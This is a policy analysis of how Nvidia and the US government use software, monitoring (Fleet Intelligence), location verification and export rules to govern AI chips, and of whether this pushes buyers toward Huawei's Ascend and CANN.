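Small owners gain most. The cluster size below which replacement software costs more than the hardware falls from 1,250 chips to 125. For large owners, the saving is a small share of the total cost, nearly all of which comes from lost speed. They benefit much only if agents also make the software faster, and the production benchmarks suggest that AI-written kernels are weakest on speed.

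AI agents also make a frozen software stack cheaper to maintain, which keeps it usable for longer. They can increasingly do the work that builds up after about three years, such as writing missing kernels and fixing incompatibilities. The owner can keep using old copies of ptxas and the driver, so this doesn't require a complete replacement for CUDA. Agents weaken the threat to withhold future libraries more than any of the portability tools do.

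AI agents help less when the owner cannot test their code cheaply. An agent can try thousands of versions of a kernel on one chip, checking each against a reference output. A fault in a driver or communication library may appear only after days on thousands of chips, so each attempt is slow and expensive. AI-written code therefore helps less with a large training cluster than with a few servers that run trained models.

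The chip requires its maker's signature on firmware, which an AI agent can't produce by programming, so it would reject the agent's firmware however good the code was. AI could still help an owner look for a flaw in the code that checks the signature. That search can succeed only if a flaw exists, whereas enough labour can always supply a missing compute kernel.

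## How are Nvidia and governments using this leverage now?

At the end of 2026, Nvidia uses its software mainly for monitoring. It offers a program that reports on its chips, and it has begun requiring some cloud companies to install the program. A company that refuses can keep using the chips it has but may struggle to buy more. The US government has tightened its rules on who may buy or rent advanced chips, and Congress is considering whether to require location checks. Neither Nvidia nor the government disables AI chips when their owner breaks a rule, though one member of Congress plans to propose licences for operating advanced GPUs.

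### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia calls its monitoring software Fleet Intelligence. The service is free, and most of it is ordinary maintenance for data centres, such as finding overheated GPUs, failing memory and inconsistent drivers. In a technical post, NVIDIA describes how it works:

1. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server that contains GPUs.
2. The agent measures the condition of the server, its GPUs, their NVLink connections and the network, and sends the results to Nvidia's cloud service.
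3. The service compares the results with earlier ones, shows the operator any faults and suggests repairs.
4. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects a signed record of each GPU's firmware and configuration. Another Nvidia service compares the record with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail.

The last step, remote attestation, matters most for governance. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so an operator could alter it to report false temperatures. But the operator could not forge a signed record, because the signing key is inside the GPU.

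However, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. On Hopper chips such as the H100, it collects only the other measurements, although Hopper can produce attestation reports for confidential computing. Nvidia does not list the older A100 as supported. The Shenzhen repair shops were fixing both the H100 and the A100 in 2025, so the tool is weakest on the hardware that smugglers are known to have moved in large numbers.

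The agent is read-only, so it cannot change a GPU's settings or stop it. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it described the data as "customer managed and customizable". That is sensible for a maintenance tool but awkward for an audit, because the company under audit should not choose what the auditor sees.

The daily check could become more useful to a regulator. Nvidia uses it partly to confirm that a GPU's configuration is up to date. If Nvidia removed an old firmware release from its list of expected values, chips frozen on that release would start to fail the check. They would still work, but their operator would have to explain the failures. This would press operators to update chips already in use, though less forcefully than CNAS's proposal for chips that refuse to run outdated firmware. Nvidia has not announced any such plan.

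### How precisely can it locate a chip?

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delay to work out where a GPU is. Nvidia's technical post does not explain the method and mentions only that operators can group their servers by site.

The usual way to locate a machine from delay is to send it a message from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which sets a limit on how far away the machine can be:

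**Maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A reply that arrives within 1 millisecond must have come from less than 100 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply from there. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that this method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Tech Times reported the estimate, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeated it. A distance of 32 kilometres corresponds to about a third of a millisecond, so a slow router or a busy server can easily spoil the measurement. The method can distinguish Malaysia from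 China, but it could confuse Singapore with Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, and it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

The result also depends on whether the GPU signs every timed reply itself. If the agent answers instead, an owner could run the agent on a computer in Singapore and forward only the daily attestation request to GPUs in Shenzhen. Voltgrid News, again citing Tech Times, adds that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake an approved location.

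On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It did not say how many are in use in total, but the covered share is probably small, because Nvidia's cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as something customers could take or leave, and changed its terms within a year:

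| Date | Nvidia's terms | What an operator risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Optional | Only the maintenance data |
| May 2026 | Available to all data-centre customers, still optional | Only the maintenance data |
| Early November 2026 | Reportedly required for official partners in Southeast Asia | Partner status |
| 30 November 2026 | Required for neoclouds outside the United States | Probably access to new chips |

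Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The later requirement covers neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that declined. Voltgrid News describes it as a condition of buying, which is the natural reading, since Nvidia has few other ways to enforce it.

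The chip enforces nothing in any of the cases in the table. Nvidia's software sends the reports, but the pressure to install it comes from partner status and the supply of new GPUs. That pressure is harder to escape than a block on driver downloads, because a cut-off customer can copy a driver from anyone who has it, while someone has to buy each additional GPU.

At least one seller has already reacted as Nvidia would hope. International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional base in Malaysia, worries that the new compliance work will slow sales to honest customers. But *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, said the company would install the software if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

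A company that plans to buy chips once and disappear, as many of Russia's suppliers did, has much less to lose. It could promise to install the agent, then never switch it on once the chips arrive.

### What happens if an operator removes the agent?

An operator can delete the agent as easily as any other program on the server. The GPUs do not check whether the agent is present, so they keep working, and Nvidia's service stops receiving reports from that server.

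Someone then has to find out why, and the reason will often be innocent. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs loses perhaps 5 to 14 a day to ordinary faults, so an operator who diverted ten a day might go unnoticed for a week or two. After two months, 600 would be missing, and the gap would be hard to explain because most of the faulty GPUs would have come back from repair.

Nvidia also says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, and inspectors could compare the serial numbers they find with Nvidia's sales records. If chips were missing, Nvidia could stop selling to the operator and inform the Commerce Department. Nvidia would then know about the diversion, so General Prohibition Ten would forbid it to service those chips.

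None of these responses disables or recovers the missing chips. Suppose a neocloud orders 2,000 GPUs every three months and diverts the first batch to China. Monitoring could keep the second batch from being diverted if Nvidia noticed and acted in time, but the first 2,000 GPUs would still be running in China. Their owner would have to run them without official support, which has only modest drawbacks for a cluster of that size.

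### Nvidia's position on kill switches

Nvidia opposes building anything stronger into the chip. When it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, the company said its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

The monitoring software does not contradict this, at least on a narrow reading. A software agent on the host does the tracking, and the operator can remove it. The GPU supplies a unique identity and a signed record of its firmware, but it cannot determine its own location, and the agent cannot turn the GPU off.

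The statement describes Nvidia's present chips, though, and barely covers what the company could add. Nvidia signs the firmware, so it could put a licence check in a future release, and any chip running that release would have a kind of kill switch. Nvidia has also restricted its own products before, with a limiter on Ethereum mining. The limiter was public and aimed at one use, so it was neither a secret backdoor nor a full kill switch, but it shows that Nvidia objects to the purpose of a lock more than to locks in general.

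Nvidia has a commercial reason to hold this position, because foreign customers may hesitate to buy chips that an American company could disable. Monitoring through removable software lets it show Congress that it is acting against smuggling while telling those customers that nobody can switch off their hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make part of the decision for Nvidia. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) summarises the findings of MIT Technology Review's November 2026 examination of the bill. As drafted, the bill would allow three kinds of check: data centre inspections, company declarations, and location signals based on communication delay.

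The bill is not yet law. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for inclusion in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. Lawmakers often attach other bills to that act to get them passed, because Congress approves a defence bill every year. They were still considering the bill at the end of the month.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical requirements privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the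 magazine's request for confirmation.

Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, and the only account of those conversations is his. Still, Nvidia's actions since then fit his account fairly well. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that it would require location checks for a whole class of customers. Inspections and written declarations are also clearly feasible, so the association's objection applies mainly to location signals.

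The objection is stronger if the aim is to catch determined smugglers. Fleet Intelligence works on recent chips for customers who agree to run it, and Nvidia can tolerate some gaps. A legal requirement might cover older chips that the tool cannot attest, and might hold Nvidia responsible when an owner fakes a location. Nvidia could honestly believe that it can build a location check but that the check would not stop a well-funded smuggler.

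Foster told the magazine that in the new year he intends to introduce stricter legislation requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. He might mean a legal permit, like a licence to run a power station. Regulators could enforce that on companies they can inspect and fine, but it would do little about a smuggled cluster in another country. He might instead mean a technical licence that the chip checks before it runs, like Petrie's offline licensing. That would move the United States from monitoring chips to controlling whether they run, and it would require Nvidia to build the sort of mechanism it says its GPUs do not have. The agreement Foster describes concerned location checks, so it is not evidence that Nvidia thinks operating licences are feasible.

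### What the remote-access rule requires

Even perfect location tracking would miss a Chinese company that rents chips in another country, because those chips are where they are supposed to be. Until November 2026, American export controls largely didn't cover such rentals, so a Chinese developer that could not legally buy H100s could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. The bureau reaffirmed it in 2014.

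A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers data centres "wherever located" if the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. A press account, Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), instead places the affected data centres in the embargoed countries.

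A company that exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides such customers with a significant amount of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several sites that work as one system.

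The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files certain reports. The table applies both requirements to a new shipment of 2,000 H100s:

| Where the data centre is | Who owns it | Who uses the chips | Licence needed under the rule? |
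|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | A Malaysian company | Local businesses | Yes, because of the country |
| Malaysia | An American company | Local businesses | No, if the exporter files the reports |
| Malaysia | An American company | A Chinese AI developer rents all 2,000 | Yes, because of the customer |
| Norway | A Norwegian company | A Chinese AI developer rents all 2,000 | Yes, because of the customer |
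| Norway | A Norwegian company | A Chinese AI developer rents 100, and no other customer is from an embargoed country | No, because 100 is below the threshold |
| Norway | A Norwegian company | A Chinese online shop uses all 2,000 to recommend products | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |

The rule also applies to chips a data centre already has. If an operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government has limited power to punish a foreign data centre directly, so, like Nvidia, it relies on the operator's wish to buy more chips. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions.

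Morrison Foerster notes that the control on data centres covers associated software and technology as well as chips. A supplier could therefore need a licence to provide some software to an operator it knows is serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Because the requirement depends on what the supplier knows, it probably matters more for software and support that Nvidia delivers to a named customer than for a driver on a public download page.

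Fleet Intelligence cannot do much to enforce the rule. It can report that 2,000 GPUs in Norway are busy, but not that the company renting them has a parent in Shanghai. The rule relies on exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. A Chinese developer could try to rent through a front company, and investigators would need contracts and payment records to discover the connection.

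The rule may also face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are open to dispute. Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide, but it also supports congressional legislation to authorize the rule explicitly.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, three days after the company announced its monitoring requirement. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators' questions about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. The US government is investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling to China. The timing suggests that political pressure strongly influenced Nvidia's decision to make an optional tool compulsory.

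Huang conceded that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to help detect and prevent this, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

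That defence rests on what Nvidia believed at the time of each sale. It will be harder to use once customers' chips report to Nvidia every day, because the company will have to explain what it did when some stopped reporting. The committee is also pursuing the government's role, and has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

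## Does using this leverage push buyers to other chips?

A customer who dislikes Nvidia's monitoring, or fears losing access to Nvidia's software, can buy from another maker next time. American officials and analysts have argued for years about how much this matters, mostly in disputes over chip sales to China. Some want to sell more chips so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American software. Others think the dependence won't last, and that using it as leverage will end it sooner.

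### The argument for keeping customers dependent

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for dependence in July 2025, when the government decided to let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a less powerful chip designed for China. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". The programs developers write for Nvidia's CUDA software make the next Nvidia chip easier to adopt than a rival's. The money from sales also goes to Nvidia instead of Huawei. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) describes Huang as one of the loudest voices in Washington for continued sales.

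Chinese buyers still depended on Nvidia in 2025. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market that year, three years after the first restrictions. China's armed forces still want Nvidia's chips because Chinese ones lag behind, according to a congressional commission quoted in AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

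Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* argues that selling a chip is more like selling a generator than supplying electricity. The maker does not control what the buyer uses it for, and the buyer can replace it later. The article notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both began on Nvidia GPUs and moved most of their work to other chips without any government telling them to. Chinese laboratories have the same commercial reasons to move, plus political ones. But they have fewer good alternatives than Google, which designed its own chips, or Anthropic, which could rent chips from Google and Amazon.

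Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, reached a similar conclusion about the H200, a stronger Hopper chip that the United States began licensing for China in January 2026. Researchers they cite estimated that the policy would let Chinese companies buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice as many as the comparable chips China was expected to make that year. Tang and Tran thought the H200s would help Chinese developers train better models in the short term without changing Beijing's plan to replace American technology. They also warned that each new layer of monitoring can shorten how long American companies have any influence, because it gives China another reason to want its own chips.

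### China's response to Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Its notice mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, a reference to proposals like the Chip Security Act. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one. The bill gave Beijing a public argument against buying the H20, even though Congress had not passed it and the chip had no tracking function.

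In September 2025 the regulator went further and reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another cut-down Nvidia chip. By early 2026 Beijing was approving some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, at a reported ratio of 70:30, presumably 70 Chinese chips for every 30 foreign ones.

By November 2026 Washington had licensed some chip sales to China, but Beijing and Nvidia were holding them back. Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter, then stopped shipping them. Nvidia also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China,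 according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". But Chinese companies don't seem eager to leave American chips yet. They bought H200s when the American and Chinese governments both allowed it, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new American limits on renting chips abroad would set "everyone back in China".

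### Huawei's substitute for CUDA

A buyer who leaves Nvidia needs another software stack as well as another chip. Huawei's is called CANN, short for Compute Architecture for Neural Networks, and it runs on the company's Ascend accelerators. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes its main parts, most of which have a close equivalent at Nvidia:

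| Job | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work on the chip | CUDA runtime | ACL |
| Ready-made compute kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN operator library |
| Writing new compute kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Recording a sequence of operations to run together | CUDA Graphs | ACL Graph |
| Connecting PyTorch to the chip | Part of PyTorch | An add-on called torch_npu |

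Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source CANN, and has been publishing it since. 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026) reports an October 2026 talk by Shao Lixin, who runs the CANN business. Outside companies and universities now take part through a steering committee and special interest groups. Huawei also offers developers free cloud access to Ascend chips and an AI assistant that writes and repairs CANN code. This is Huawei's own account, so it is better evidence of what the company offers than of how well it works.

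PyTorch support on Ascend is fairly good. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), an image model trained and served entirely on Ascend, used one added import at the start of each program to redirect PyTorch's CUDA calls to the Huawei chip, so those calls did not have to be rewritten by hand. But one important part of the model, which used a Triton kernel on GPUs, had to be rebuilt with a Huawei function. Yu found another gap: the software for running finished models could not use the PyTorch compiler that generates Triton kernels, and operations that Huawei's library did not cover ran in a slower mode.

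On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, released a version of TileLang for Huawei's Ascend chips, along with libraries for matrix multiplication, communication and attention. DeepSeek said that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart, and that several components perform close to the hardware's limits, as Long Yue (龙玥) reports in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. The tools still build on Huawei's CANN software, according to Uko (2026) in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. A developer who moves to them therefore depends on Huawei instead of Nvidia, though more of the source code is available.

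CANN fared worse in Yu's field study. He ran two large models on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. To get them working, he had to make 12 changes to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and switch off several features that speed up processing. The chips also crashed intermittently under load, so he had another program check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when it failed. Both models eventually gave correct answers. Yu concluded that most of the cost of the move was engineering rather than hardware. He tested only one version on one machine, and expected later releases to fix some of the faults.

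### Running models on Ascend

Running a finished model (inference) is easier to move to other chips than training, because it needs few chips to work together and engineers can compare the new system's answers with the old system's.

DeepSeek has already moved much of its inference to other chips. When it released its V4 model in April 2026, only CUDA and Huawei's software supported the model well from the first day, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. Only CUDA had done so for DeepSeek's previous generation. AMD's software initially produced just one or two tokens (word fragments) per second for each user. The comparison with AMD is a little unfair, because DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not American chipmakers, early access to V4, according to *Part 2*, a newsletter article on DeepSeek and Huawei.

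DeepSeek served part of its paid V4 service on Huawei chips from launch. In December it published performance figures for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on the Ascend 950. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at roughly 138 tokens per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The wait was short largely because DeepSeek had already processed and cached most of the input in earlier requests. The code released with these figures also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the company has kept the option of using either.

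### Training models on Ascend

Training is harder to move to other chips than inference, partly because it needs extra compute kernels to work out how each part of the model should change. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from Chinese officials. DeepSeek could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

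DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used to train V4. Huawei said its chips did part of the training for V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek said it had shown that TileLang worked on Nvidia's platform and that most of the kernels used to train V4 were written in it. Since the Ascend version came out five months after V4, Nvidia chips probably did most of the training.

Other Chinese teams have published results for training on the Ascend 910C, an older chip. They measure efficiency as the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into useful calculations for the model:

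| Project | What the team did | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), with public settings | Further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters | 11.7% |
| *SLAI T-Rex*, after optimisation | The same | 34.2% |
| *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) | Short test with a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 cards | 19.1% |

For comparison, Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024, though that model's simpler design made high efficiency easier to reach. The optimised *SLAI T-Rex* result is therefore respectable, but the team had to redesign how it divided the model among the chips and rewrite important kernels, partly with an AI agent. Before these changes, communication took up 52 per cent of the chips' working time.

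The 384 cards in the *HyperParallel-FSDP* test processed 36.4 billion tokens a day. At that rate, they would take about 406 days to process the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Ten times as many cards could finish in about 41 days if they lost no efficiency, but in 2025 DeepSeek had trouble keeping thousands of cards running together.

DeepSeek's next model should be a better test. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the company plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027. The report comes from a Chinese newspaper's industry sources, so the plan could easily change.

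### Willing to leave, but short of chips

Even a developer with working Ascend software may not be able to buy the chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028, but say that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that DeepSeek and other buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was already at 98 per cent of capacity.

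Huawei reportedly aimed to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950 series chips in 2026 (domain-b, *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*). Many of the chips come out of the factory below specification. Shan and Patel explain that Huawei sorts processors and memory by quality and combines the weaker parts into cheaper models.

Huawei's planned output is small compared with the computing capacity Chinese companies hoped to rent abroad. Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. TrendForce cites an estimate that puts Huawei's Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200. If each 950PR replaces one H100, Huawei's entire 2026 target would cover about 42 per cent of the planned growth of 1.8 million, and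 many of those chips already have buyers.

The shortage also shows how much computing power Beijing will give up for independence. Beijing held back 600,000 H200s, equal to 80 per cent of Huawei's target for the year, and each H200 is probably somewhat more capable than an Ascend 950PR.

### The price of switching limits the leverage

A buyer will accept governance rules on a chip only while they cost less than switching to a chip without them. Suppose a governed chip costs $30,000, and an ungoverned rival costs $25,000 but does 60 per cent of the work. Matching one governed chip then takes 1.67 rivals, which cost about $41,700. If adapting the software costs $50 million for a cluster that replaces 10,000 governed chips, that adds $5,000 per governed chip replaced. Switching would therefore cost the buyer about $16,700 more per governed chip than staying.

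If the governed chip might be shut down soon after purchase, with a loss of the full $30,000, the buyer should switch once the chance of this exceeds 56 per cent. The table shows how this limit falls as the rival improves:

| Rival chip | Extra hardware cost | Software cost | Total cost of switching | Shutdown risk at which the buyer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, with immature software | $11,700 | $5,000 | $16,700 | 56% |
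| Slower, with mature software | $11,700 | $500 | $12,200 | 41% |
| Equal in speed and price, with mature software | $0 | $500 | $500 | 2% |

In this example, better rival software alone makes only a modest difference, because the rival's hardware is still slower. If the hardware also catches up, a buyer would leave over a very small risk. But if a shortage makes the rival's chips unavailable for a year, switching also means losing a year of work, so a buyer may tolerate even a harsh rule.

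The limit is higher for chips that a customer already owns, since replacing them means paying for a new cluster. A government could therefore get more leverage from existing chips than from new sales, but other customers would notice and account for it in their next order. Huawei's chips are outside American control, but Beijing could attach its own conditions to them.

### Did the restrictions cause the switching?

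A rise in sales of Huawei's Ascend chips doesn't prove that American leverage backfired. China wanted its own chips long before anyone proposed locks for Nvidia's. Its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, and Huawei introduced CANN, its software for Ascend chips, in 2018, four years before Washington restricted AI accelerators. Price can also drive companies away from Nvidia, as it probably did at Google.

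Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the causes:

- **Purchases when both governments allow them.** If Chinese companies turned down H200s at a fair price, that would suggest they feared American control. The $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter suggests that most did not fear it enough to refuse.
- **Prices.** If buyers moved to Huawei to save money, they should hesitate when its chips become more expensive. A Chinese news headline from September 2026 reported that Huawei and its rival Cambricon had raised some prices by 20 to 50 per cent within two months, while demand stayed strong. Price is therefore unlikely to be the main reason.
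- **Buyers' own records.** Tender documents or board minutes that mention tracking or shutdown would be direct evidence, particularly if they predated government orders to buy Chinese.

The cleanest test may come from outside China. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States but not to those inside it. Researchers could compare how the two groups' purchases change:

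**Effect of monitoring = change in non-Nvidia share among covered companies − change among exempt companies**

If the share rose from 5 to 12 per cent among the covered companies and from 5 to 9 per cent among the exempt ones, monitoring would account for 3 percentage points of the covered companies' increase. The researchers would have to exclude companies affected by the remote-access rule and countries whose governments promote local chips. They should also record which chips the companies bought instead. AMD's chips are subject to American export law but not to Nvidia's monitoring, so a shift to AMD would suggest that buyers disliked the monitoring itself. A shift to Huawei, which according to TechNode began offering Ascend 950 computing overseas in December, would suggest a broader distrust of American suppliers.
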